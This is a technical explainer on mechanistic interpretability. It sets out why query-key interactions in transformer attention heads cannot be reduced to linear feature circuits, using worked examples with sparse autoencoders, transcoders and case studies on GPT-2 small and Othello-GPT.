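# Why query-key interactions in attention do not reduce to linear feature circuits

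## Attention heads, features and what a linear feature circuit requires

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out which computations produce its output. Much of this research is a search for circuits, which are small parts of a network that together account for one behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text. The parts of a linear feature circuit are called features. Each feature is a direction in the space of the model's internal vectors that represents one recognisable property and is active on few inputs. Fixed weights connect the features, so the input to a later feature is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier ones.

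Nearly all current language models are transformers, which move information between words through components called attention heads. These heads only partly fit the linear picture. The information a head copies from a word is a linear function of the vector at that word, but the amount it copies depends on the query-key interaction, a comparison between two words that has no equally simple description in terms of features.

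### Tokens, the residual stream and one head

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a score to every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the token's embedding, or starting vector, plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

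Each layer is either an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer or an attention layer. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, passes each resulting number, called a neuron, through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. An attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several parallel heads, each of which adds its result to the stream independently of the others.

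One head has four weight matrices. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a short vector called a query, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn the stream at each position $j$ into a key and a value. These vectors often have only 64 or 128 entries. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps from this small space back into the stream. The head first computes an attention score for each pair of positions:

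$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j$$

Position $i$ is the query side, the one that receives information, and position $j$ is the key side, the one that may supply it. (Most models also divide the score by a constant, which one can absorb into the weights.) A softmax then turns the scores for one query position into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

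The weights are positive and sum to one over the positions that $i$ can attend to, which in these models are $i$ itself and everything before it. Together they form the attention pattern. The head's output at position $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices appear only in pairs. The product $W_Q^{T} W_K$, which interpretability researchers call the QK circuit, governs where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, the OV circuit, governs what information the head copies from an attended position and the direction in which it adds that information to the residual stream.

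When Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the weights of one-layer models, they frequently found a type of error that illustrates the split between the QK and OV circuits. Suppose a single head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output doesn't depend on the attending word, so the head must also raise the scores of the wrong completions "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

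### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector have no meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. MLP neurons are also poor units of analysis. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, even though the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers who accept this look for features as directions that combine many neurons, and they train a second network to find them.

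The most common such network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate it with the sentence "Sally threw the ball to me". On the token "me", an SAE might split the activation vector into a "personal pronoun" feature, an "indirect object" feature and a "playing sports" feature. The example is hypothetical, but it conveys the sort of list a researcher hopes to get. The computation has two steps:

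$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$ that determines how strongly the feature activates, and a decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$ that gives the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The features usually far outnumber the dimensions of the stream. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the size of the activations, which drives most of them to zero. L0, the average number of features active at once, measures this sparsity.

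A transcoder has the same architecture and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Because it approximates the layer's computation, it helps explain how one feature produces another, whereas an SAE only describes what an activation contains.

The substitution would be of little use if it made the features harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues checked this on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, by rating 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which were which. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Because the samples were small and the researchers rated the features themselves, the result supports only the claim that the two kinds of feature are roughly equally interpretable.

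### Closure

Take two transcoder features at the same token position, a source $s$ in an earlier layer and a target $t$ in a later one. The target's encoder vector $e_t$ forms a dot product with the residual stream. The stream is a sum of everything that earlier layers added, and one term in that sum is the source's activation $a_s$ times its decoder vector $d_s$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the source's direct contribution to the target is

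$$a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Dunefsky and colleagues call the first factor, the activation, input-dependent because it changes from prompt to prompt. They call the second, the dot product, input-invariant because it involves only trained weights and so is the same for every input. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same factorisation and call this property "edge invariance", where an edge is the contribution of one feature to the input of a later one.

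Now suppose that this held for everything that feeds the target. Its total input $u_t$ and its activation $a_t$ would then be

$$u_t = b_t + \sum_s w_{st}\, a_s, \qquad a_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_t)$$

where no weight $w_{st}$ and no bias $b_t$ depends on the prompt. Call this property closure: every feature's input is a sum of earlier activations times weights that do not depend on the input. The word fits because the description never has to leave the vocabulary of features. Activations go in, an activation comes out, and that activation is ready to serve as the source of the next edge.

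In an invented example, a target feature has a bias of −0.7 and receives edges from a "surname" feature with weight 0.4 and an "inside brackets" feature with weight 0.5. On one prompt, their activations are 3 and 2, so the target activates at 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.7 = 1.5. On another prompt, the activations are 1 and 0, so the input is 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 and the target stays at zero. The weights are the same on both prompts.

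A transcoder feature's ReLU is nonlinear, but it is admissible in a linear feature circuit because it is applied only once, to a single linear sum. The input to the ReLU splits cleanly into contributions from earlier features, and the ReLU then either passes the total on or blocks it. In the original MLP, an earlier feature spreads over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and a later SAE feature reads from many of those neurons at once. How much of the earlier feature gets through depends on the state of every neuron on the way, which other features help to set. One can still compute the later feature's sensitivity to the earlier one on a given prompt, but that sensitivity changes with the prompt.

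Ge and colleagues note that each one-step edge is linear, but the indirect effect of a feature several steps back may not be, because a gate along the way may be shut. They suggest that in practice, if a feature's main contributor activates again on a new input, the feature will probably activate too, unless other features with negative weights have also become active.

Even for transcoders, closure is only approximate. The transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, and the part it misses enters the residual stream as an error term that belongs to no feature. Layer normalisation also rescales the stream before it enters each layer. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this operation folds into the weights, except for one scaling factor that depends on the input. This factor is a fairly minor problem because it multiplies all the direct contributions to a given target by the same number,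 which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. The formula for the edge also assumes that the target is active. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which applies the factorisation to image models, states a version of this condition for transcoders that keep only the *k* largest activations, where the derivation takes as given which features are kept on a particular input.

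### What a fixed edge is good for

A researcher who only wants to explain one output on one prompt doesn't need fixed weights. Dunefsky and colleagues use an example about names to show why fixed weights help with generalisation. Suppose an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to activate. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same on another input, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes activates without the later feature activating. Averaging over many inputs doesn't fully help, since it loses the information about which connections mattered on any single one. With a fixed weight and a variable activation, a researcher can separate how features are connected in general from which connections mattered on a given input.

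The same paper describes a real case much like the hypothetical one. Dunefsky and colleagues chose a random feature in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, and tried to work out what it responded to without reading any text that activated it. Along the way, they examined an intermediate feature in layer 6. Two first-layer features had the strongest fixed connections to it. One responds to word pieces such as "kowski" and "chenko", and the other to names such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins". They inferred from these weights that the intermediate feature was about surnames in general. Combining this with evidence from individual activations, they guessed that the original feature marks semicolons inside academic citations, and the text that activated it most strongly supported the guess. *Circuit Insights* (2025) builds on the same separation of activations from fixed connections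 and aims to automate feature interpretation.

Fixed weights can still be hard to interpret, as Ameisen and colleagues found for most of the weights they computed for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. One cause was interference, the stray weights that superposition creates between unrelated features. The weights became easier to interpret when they restricted the analysis to features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-number addition prompts. For instance, a feature for "say a number ending in 5" received input from features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The other cause was that many features influence each other only through attention heads, which direct weights do not capture.

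### Fixing the attention pattern

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues pointed out that an attention head is linear once its attention pattern is fixed. They proposed a thought experiment on a model with attention layers but no MLPs. The model runs once to record every head's attention pattern, then runs again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run, every $A_{ij}$ in the output formula above is a constant, so the model only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds. The scores for the next token are therefore a linear function of the input tokens. In feature terms, an edge through a head has a weight equal to $A_{ij}$ times a number that depends only on the model's weights.

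This is still the usual way to build feature circuits. For example, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors constant for each prompt, so all remaining dependencies between its transcoder features are linear.

But the recorded pattern belongs to one prompt. Elhage and colleagues noted that when one head's output feeds the values of a later head, the two behave like a single head, because two successive moves of information amount to one move. When the output feeds the later head's queries or keys, it changes that head's pattern, and the two can't be simplified in this way. The factor $A_{ij}$ depends on the residual stream at position $i$ and at every position that $i$ can attend to, so the features active at those positions help set the weights of the edges that carry them. Whether anything like closure still holds when the pattern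 can vary with these features depends on how the score and the softmax combine their activations.

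## One attention head worked by hand

The query and the key are both linear in the residual stream, so we can expand an attention score in terms of features by substituting an SAE's description of each position.

### Expanding the score

Write $f_{i,p}$ for the activation of feature $p$ at position $i$, $d_p$ for the feature's decoder vector, $b$ for the SAE's decoder bias and $\varepsilon_i$ for whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Then

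$$x_i = b + \sum_p f_{i,p}\, d_p + \varepsilon_i$$

Let $M$ stand for $W_Q^{T} W_K$. Leaving the errors out for a moment and multiplying out the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_p \sum_q f_{i,p}\, f_{j,q}\, w_{pq} \;+\; \sum_q f_{j,q}\, b^{T} M d_q \;+\; \sum_p f_{i,p}\, d_p^{T} M b \;+\; b^{T} M b$$

$$w_{pq} = d_p^{T} M d_q$$

The number $w_{pq}$ is the pair weight of query-side feature $p$ and key-side feature $q$. It depends only on trained weights, so it is the same on every prompt. Ge and colleagues write out the same double sum, but they describe the stream as the combined output of all earlier layers, each with its own SAE, so the two features in a pair can come from different dictionaries. Putting the errors back adds five more groups of terms, each combining an error on one side with the features, the bias or the error on the other. The total then equals the score exactly.

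The weight of a feature pair depends on which feature is on the query side, because $M$ is generally not symmetric. A "verb" feature on the query side and a "subject" feature on the key side generally have a different pair weight from the same two features with their roles swapped.

The pair weight also equals $(W_Q d_p)\cdot(W_K d_q)$, a dot product in the head's small space. It is large and positive when the two features point the same way after being mapped into that space. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, likewise attribute high attention scores to the alignment of query and key features in low-dimensional subspaces. A 64-dimensional space cannot hold thousands of mutually perpendicular directions, and two random unit vectors in it typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.125. So most pair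 weights are nonzero, even for unrelated features. A dictionary of 16,000 features has 256 million pair weights in every head, and if 50 features are active at each position, 2,500 of those weights contribute to each score.

The terms with the SAE's bias are simpler. The one that contains $f_{j,q}$ raises the head's score for certain key-side features, whatever the query. The last two terms are the same for every key position, so the softmax removes them. Some models also add trained bias vectors to their queries and keys. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) shows that these need no separate treatment, because the softmax cancels part of what they add and a constant direction in the residual stream can reproduce the rest.

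### Why a pair's credit does not divide

Suppose query feature A has activation 2, key feature B has activation 1, and the pair has weight 1. The pair then adds 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 to the score. Switching off A, B, or both removes that 2. If A and B each contributed a separate part of the score, the losses from switching them off individually would add up to the joint loss of 2, but they add up to 4.

The term cannot be written as any sum $g(f_A) + h(f_B)$. It is zero whenever B is off, whatever the value of $f_A$, so $g$ would have to be constant. By the same argument, $h$ would have to be constant. The sum would then be zero on every prompt, but the term is 2 on this one.

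Crediting each feature with half is a possible convention, but A's share would then double whenever B's activation doubled, even if A stayed the same. The expansion does show that the score is linear in the key-side features when the query side is held constant. B's weight is 2 here, but it would be 0.5 on a prompt where A's activation is 0.5.

### One edge with three strengths

This example places the pair in a head with only two positions. Position 2 is the query position and can attend to position 1 and to itself. Feature A is active at position 2, and feature B at position 1. A value feature, V, is also active at position 1, with an activation of 4 on every prompt. The OV circuit connects V to a target feature at position 2 in the next layer, with weight $e_t^{T} W_O W_V d_V = 0.5$. The strength of the edge from V to the target is therefore the attention on position 1 multiplied by 4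 × 0.5 = 2. The target has a bias of −0.8 and no inputs other than V.

With A and B active, position 1 scores 2 and position 2 scores 0, so position 1 receives $e^2/(e^2+e^0) = 0.88$ of the attention. On a second prompt, A is off, so both scores are 0 and the attention divides evenly. On a third prompt, A and B are active as before, but a key feature C is also active at position 2, with an activation of 2 and a pair weight of 1 with A. Position 2 therefore scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.

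| Prompt | Score of position 1 | Score of position 2 | Attention to position 1 | Edge from V to target | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B active | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.96 |
| A off | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| A, B and C active | 2 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |

V's activation and all the weights are the same in every row, yet the edge has three different strengths, and the target goes from strongly active to inactive. Closure fails here because the number that multiplies V's activation depends on the prompt.

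C switches the target off even though it has no value path to the target and does not affect the score of position 1, which is 2 with or without C. A graph built with the attention pattern frozen from the third prompt would contain a weak edge from V to the target and no edge from C.

Feature A's effect on the edge doesn't have a consistent sign. On the first prompt, switching A off weakens the edge from 1.76 to 1.00. On the third prompt, switching A off sets both scores to zero, which strengthens the edge from 0.24 to 1.00. Whether A supports or inhibits the target depends on which key-side features are active and at which positions.

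### How the softmax couples positions

The derivative of the softmax gives the general rule behind these numbers. It is easiest to start from the logarithm of an attention weight:

$$\log A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log \sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}$$

Now change one score, $s_{ik}$, slightly. The first term changes only if $k$ is the same position as $j$. The second term has the derivative $e^{s_{ik}} / \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}$, which is just $A_{ik}$. Since the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, multiplying through by $A_{ij}$ gives

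$$\frac{\partial A_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ij}\,(\delta_{jk} - A_{ik})$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise.

Increasing a position's score raises its weight at a rate of $A_{ij}(1 - A_{ij})$. That rate is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5, 0.105 when it is 0.88, and close to zero when it is near 0 or 1, which makes gradient-based estimates of effects unreliable. Increasing the score of another position $k$ lowers the weight at a rate of $A_{ij}A_{ik}$. The gains and losses cancel because the weights sum to one. So every pair that is active at any position the query can attend to has some influence on every attention weight for that query.

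One more step leads to the head's output. Write $o_k = W_O W_V x_k$ for what position $k$ would supply if it received all the attention, so that $h_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\, o_k$. Substituting the derivative gives

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_{ik}} = A_{ik}\,(o_k - h_i)$$

Raising the score of position $k$ moves the output from the current average toward the vector that position supplies. If every position supplied the same vector, changing the attention scores would not change the output.

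Finally, suppose that query feature $p$ becomes slightly more active, with keys and values held constant. It raises each score $s_{ik}$ at some rate $g_k$, which depends on the features active at position $k$. Adding up the effects over all positions gives

$$\sum_k A_{ik}\, g_k\,(o_k - h_i)$$

This is the covariance between $g_k$ and $o_k$, with the positions weighted by attention. A query feature therefore strengthens an edge to a target if it raises the scores of positions that supply more than the average amount to that target. On the first prompt, A raises the score of position 1, where V is, at a rate of 1 and doesn't change the score of position 2, so its effect is positive. On the third prompt, C causes A to raise the score of position 2 at a rate of 2, so A's effect is negative.

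*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies the pair expansion to a commercial language model and acknowledges the same limitation. The terms add up to the score at one position, but why a head attended there may depend on why it didn't attend somewhere else. Researchers can examine the terms at every position, including negative terms, but the paper gives no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter.

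### Contributions that the softmax removes

Add the same number $c$ to every score for one query position. Each exponential gains the factor $e^c$, in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c}\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} = A_{ij}$$

A feature can therefore contribute to scores without affecting the head's attention. Suppose the first prompt also has a query feature D with an activation of 3, and D has a pair weight of 1 with a key feature whose activation is 1 at both positions. The scores rise from 2 and 0 to 5 and 3, and position 1 still receives 0.88 of the attention. A researcher who ranked the contributions to position 1's score would put D's pair first, with 3, ahead of A and B, with 2, even though removing D wouldn't change the head's attention. The two bias terms that don't depend on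 the key position also have no effect, because they add the same amount to every score.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a real case when they computed pair weights between SAE features in the open models Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma the averages were positive in the middle layers, where they expected attention to rely most on features. In Llama they were almost uniformly negative at every depth, as if the features mostly repelled attention. Liu and Deng point out that these results need not be contradictory, because only the differences between scores affect the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that QK weights for different queries aren't comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them. Shift invariance may also be one reason for this difficulty, since it means each query's scores have their own arbitrary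 zero.

Large differences among low scores can also be irrelevant. If the first prompt had a third position with a score of −10, that position would receive about five millionths of the attention. Lowering its score to −14 would barely change the pattern, although a change of 4 at position 2 was enough to switch the target off. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "attention-irrelevant variance" and treats it as a separate obstacle from bilinearity. A dictionary trained to rebuild queries and keys accurately would use much of its capacity on distinctions that have no effect.

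Some of the expansion does survive the softmax. The ratio of two attention weights has no denominator left in it, so

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

The right-hand side is a sum of pair terms, so a comparison between two positions decomposes exactly into feature pairs. On the third prompt, the sum for position 1 against position 2 is −2, made up of +2 from A with B and −4 from A with C. But an edge requires the attention weight itself, which depends on the scores of all the positions.

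### Normalisation and rotary position encoding

The head worked by hand leaves out layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream at each position by a measure of its length. All the feature pairs within one attention score share the same scaling, as do the edges into one transcoder feature. The scaling differs between scores for different key positions because the residual stream has a different length at each one.

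Suppose an unrelated feature becomes active at position 1 on the first prompt. It has no pair weight with A, but it makes the vector at position 1 1.5 times as long. The score of position 1 falls from 2 to 1.33, and its share of the attention falls from 0.88 to 0.79. An unrelated feature on the query side shrinks all the scores for that query by the same factor, which makes the attention pattern more even.

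Menary and colleagues prove that a head can read one part of the stream without such interference only if each part has a constant length and is perpendicular to the others. To test how much violating these conditions matters, they changed the lengths of the vectors in models trained to add numbers. Changes of up to 10% caused circuit collapse, their term for a head that had concentrated on one token switching to another, in about 1% of cases. This test measured sensitivity to simulated noise, and they did not show the interference occurring naturally. They expect a fully trained model to have learned to manage it on familiar inputs.

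Many models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* explains that the matrix in the score then depends on the distance between the two positions. Each feature pair therefore needs a separate weight for each distance instead of a single weight. For example, A and B might attract attention when they are adjacent but not when they are twenty tokens apart. The weights still don't depend on the text's content.

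### How the difficulty compounds with depth

Even a model with no softmax would be hard to reduce to edges. Let the score multiply the value directly:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

If we ignore biases, each term in the output is now a fixed coefficient times the product of a query-side activation, a key-side activation and a value activation, so the output is a polynomial of degree three in the features.

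A second such layer reads queries, keys and values from a stream that contains the original features, of degree one, and the output of the first layer, of degree three. Each term in its output multiplies one factor from the query, one from the key and one from the value, so it has degree 3, 5, 7 or 9. A term of degree nine can involve features at five different positions. The maximum degree triples with each layer, so twelve such layers, the depth of GPT-2 small, would reach degree 531,441. Most of the terms might well be negligible, but we couldn't tell which from the weights alone, because the size of a term also depends on which features tend to be active together. With the softmax restored, the output is no longer a polynomial.

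Elhage and colleagues did the corresponding expansion for two-layer attention-only models, keeping the softmax. In the first layer, the score depends only on two tokens and a table of fixed weights. In the second layer, the query and the key can each come directly from a token or through a first-layer head, and every term that goes through such a head contains that head's attention pattern.

Induction heads, which complete repeated phrases, are the standard example. Suppose a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and now reaches "Harry" again. At the first "Potter", a first-layer head attended to the preceding token and added the feature "the previous token was Harry" to the residual stream. In the second layer, the key at "Potter" contains that feature, and it matches the feature "this token is Harry" in the query at the new "Harry". The induction head therefore attends to "Potter" and raises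 its score as the next token. But the key-side feature is active only because of where the first-layer head attended, so explaining the match also requires explaining that head's scores and softmax.

### Making each pair a node

A natural reply is to give the graph a node for each feature pair at each pair of positions, with the product $f_{i,p} f_{j,q}$ as its activation. The score is then a sum of these activations multiplied by constant pair weights, which seems to restore closure.

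Within one layer, the idea is sound and can produce readable descriptions. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) starts with features already extracted before and after an attention layer. It then expresses the head's computation as a weighted sum over feature interactions between positions. Each term works as a rule that if feature *a* occurs and feature *b* occurs later, a certain output feature becomes more or less likely.

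The trouble begins with the inputs to the pair nodes. A feature in a linear circuit receives one sum, whereas a pair node multiplies two. Suppose that both members of the pair are active, and ignore their biases. If earlier features $a_s$ feed the query-side member with weights $u_s$, and earlier features $a_t$ feed the key-side member with weights $v_t$, the node's activation is

$$\Big(\sum_s u_s a_s\Big)\Big(\sum_t v_t a_t\Big) = \sum_s \sum_t u_s v_t\, a_s a_t$$

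The effect of one source $a_s$ on the node is $u_s$ times the activation of the key-side member, so the edge into the node changes with the prompt, as the original edge did.

Suppose two earlier features each contribute 1 to A, and two others each contribute 0.5 to B. The node multiplies A by B, so its activation is 2 × 1 = 2. Removing one of A's sources lowers the activation to 1, and so does removing one of B's. If these were ordinary edges, removing both sources would lower it by 2, to zero, but it falls only to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. So multiplying fixed weights along each chain of edges and adding up the chains does not give the correct effect.

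The weights would be fixed again if the sources were also pairs, with $a_s a_t$ as a node. Those nodes would then need groups of four features as inputs, and so on back through the model. A dictionary of 16,000 features has 256 million ordered pairs and about $6.6 \times 10^{16}$ ordered groups of four, not counting positions. Because of the ReLUs, the expansion above also holds only while both members of the pair are active. Even a complete set of pair nodes would yield only the scores, which the softmax must still turn into weights that each multiply a value feature.

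### Products without a softmax

The product and the softmax are separate difficulties, and one can study the product alone in a different kind of layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse MLP layers that compute two linear functions of the same vector and multiply them entry by entry:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

A further matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. Any single output of the layer has the form $x^{T} B x$, where $B$ is a fixed matrix of interactions between inputs. An attention score has the same form, except that its two vectors can come from different positions. Pearce and colleagues use one SAE for the layer's input and another for its output to obtain a fixed weight for every combination of two input features and one output feature.

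Pearce and colleagues used these weights to find a small circuit in a six-layer model trained on short, simple stories. One output feature activates on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and input features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output feature behaves like an AND gate that needs both. They chose this example by hand, but also checked output features more widely in three models, the largest with 16 layers. They broke each feature's interaction matrix into eigenvectors, which are directions that contribute to the output independently of one another. For most features, two eigenvectors were enough to predict the activation with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

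So a layer can contain a product and still be readable, because its interactions are in the weights and are often simple. But the circuits Pearce and colleagues found stay within a single layer. Stacking bilinear layers doubles the degree each time, so the product is enough to stop edges from chaining. Both sides of a bilinear MLP also read the same vector, so they could replace $B$ with a symmetric matrix without changing the output, which guarantees real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors. Attention lacks this advantage because a query and a key usually come from different vectors.

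The softmax adds a problem that analyzing the weights cannot solve. In a bilinear MLP, an active feature pair makes the same contribution regardless of what is at other positions. In an attention head, the effect of the same contribution depends on the scores at other positions, which depend on the prompt. When Liu and Deng tried to identify important features from weights alone, they had to assume those other scores. They applied a softmax to each row of their table of pair weights, as if every feature in the dictionary sat at its own position with the same activation, which is not the case in any real prompt.

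The method still picked out features with real effects on attention. Liu and Deng took features that the simulated patterns marked as specialised and switched off each one on the prompt where it was most active. For comparison, they switched off an unspecialised feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Switching off the specialised features changed the relevant head's attention far more, with median ratios of at least 43 for features chosen for their query-side role and at least 9 for those chosen for their key-side role. Pair weights therefore help identify which features can change a head's attention. But Liu and Deng tested each feature on a prompt favourable to it, and they measured which features had larger effects, not whether the weights could predict the strength of an edge on a new prompt.

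## Expanding attention scores into feature pairs in Othello-GPT and GPT-2 small

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) expanded an attention score by model component (a whole attention head or MLP layer) before researchers expanded attention scores into SAE features. The algebra is the same as for features, with every query-side component multiplied with every key-side component.

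### One score split by component

McDougall and colleagues studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (this section numbers both from zero). The head's main role is copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

They used idealised inputs to read the QK circuit from the weights. The query was the direction in the residual stream that predicts one token, and the key was the first MLP layer's output for one token. Each query-key product is a pair weight, with token directions in place of SAE features. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the query that predicts a token matched that token's key more strongly than any other key.

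They then took sentences that name two people, have one of them give something to the other, and break off just before the recipient's name. The head attends more to the recipient's earlier mention than to the giver's. With $i$ as the last position, $j$ as the recipient's name and $k$ as the giver's first mention, McDougall and colleagues decomposed the difference between the two scores:

$$s_{ij} - s_{ik} = x_i^{T} M\,(x_j - x_k)$$

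Anything that raises both scores equally cancels, so the arbitrary zero of each query's scores doesn't affect the result. At layer 10 there are about 130 earlier components on each of the query and key sides, or some 17,000 pairs. The largest terms paired two heads in layer 9 with the first MLP layer. Those heads are name movers, which copy the recipient's name to the last position, so the query contains a predicted name and the key identifies a token, which agrees with the weights.

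The agreement weakened when they split the query side of these terms into a part along the direction that predicts the recipient's name and a part perpendicular to it. For both name movers, the perpendicular part contributed slightly more, and they could not say what it represents. On ordinary text, they recomputed the head's attention using only the directions that predict tokens already present. This preserved 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised the figure to 61%. A table of pair weights can therefore look almost perfect on idealised inputs but omit much of what drives the head on ordinary text.

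### Feature pairs in Othello-GPT

SAE features can describe such leftover directions without anyone choosing them in advance. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Othello-GPT, a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters that reads the moves of an Othello game as tokens and predicts legal next moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip trapped discs of the other colour.

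He and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each attention and MLP layer. They preferred this to training SAEs on the residual stream at different depths, because those SAEs learn unrelated sets of features, which can't be subtracted from each other to find what a layer added. With SAEs on the layer outputs, the residual stream at any depth is a sum of features from earlier layers, plus errors, so the query and key sides of an attention score can both be expanded directly into these terms.

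Their example is head 0 in layer 1, which attends to the opponent's moves. They expanded its score between move 14 (the query) and move 13 (the key). On the key side, the strongest pairs contained the position embedding (the vector that encodes a token's position) and two features that mark move 13 as white. On the query side, they contained the position embedding and a feature that marks move 14 as black. Players normally alternate, so it makes sense for position to carry information about colour.

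A white move is a good target for a black query but a poor one for a white query, so the score for "white" on the key side must depend on the query.

As He and colleagues acknowledge, the expansion does not fully explain the attention pattern, because it decomposes each score separately and does not compare their strengths. The pairs account for the high score of move 13, but the attention move 13 receives also depends on the scores of move 14 itself and the twelve earlier moves.

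The expansion was also far from sparse. He et al. counted about 1,000 active features in the residual stream at each position, so a single score expands into around a million products. They attribute this partly to the game, which seems to need many features at once, and partly to a sparsity penalty that was probably too weak.

The MLP layers required an approximation. For a given model input, He and colleagues recorded what proportion of each neuron's pre-activation its nonlinearity let through, treated that proportion as constant, and divided the rest of the calculation among the input features. To check this method, they compared the five most important inputs it found for each of 180 MLP features with the five found by removing inputs one at a time. On average, 68% of the inputs that appeared on at least one list appeared on both. They ran no such comparison for attention scores, because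 their expansion involves no approximation beyond the SAEs' errors and the treatment of layer normalisation.

### Tracing the value paths first

Three months later, several of the same researchers studied GPT-2 small. Ge and colleagues replaced the MLP approximation with transcoders, which left attention as the main obstacle to a linear graph. They dealt with attention in two steps.

The first step is to trace an output, such as the score of a predicted token or the activation of one feature, back to what produced it. With the attention scores from one prompt held fixed, the active features form a linear graph whose edges run through transcoders and OV circuits.

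Even on one prompt the graph is large, so they prune it with a method they call hierarchical attribution. Each feature $v$ receives a score for its effect on the target $t$, equal to its activation times the derivative of the target with respect to it:

$$\mathrm{attr}_{v,t} = a_v \,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

Ordinary attribution computes all these scores in one pass from the target back to the input, then deletes the features below a threshold. Hierarchical attribution deletes them during the pass. Suppose feature S adds 0.6 to the target directly and another 0.3 through feature R, and the threshold is 0.5. The ordinary method gives S a score of 0.9 and then deletes R, so S's score still includes the 0.3 that passed through R. The hierarchical method deletes R first and gives S a score of 0.6.

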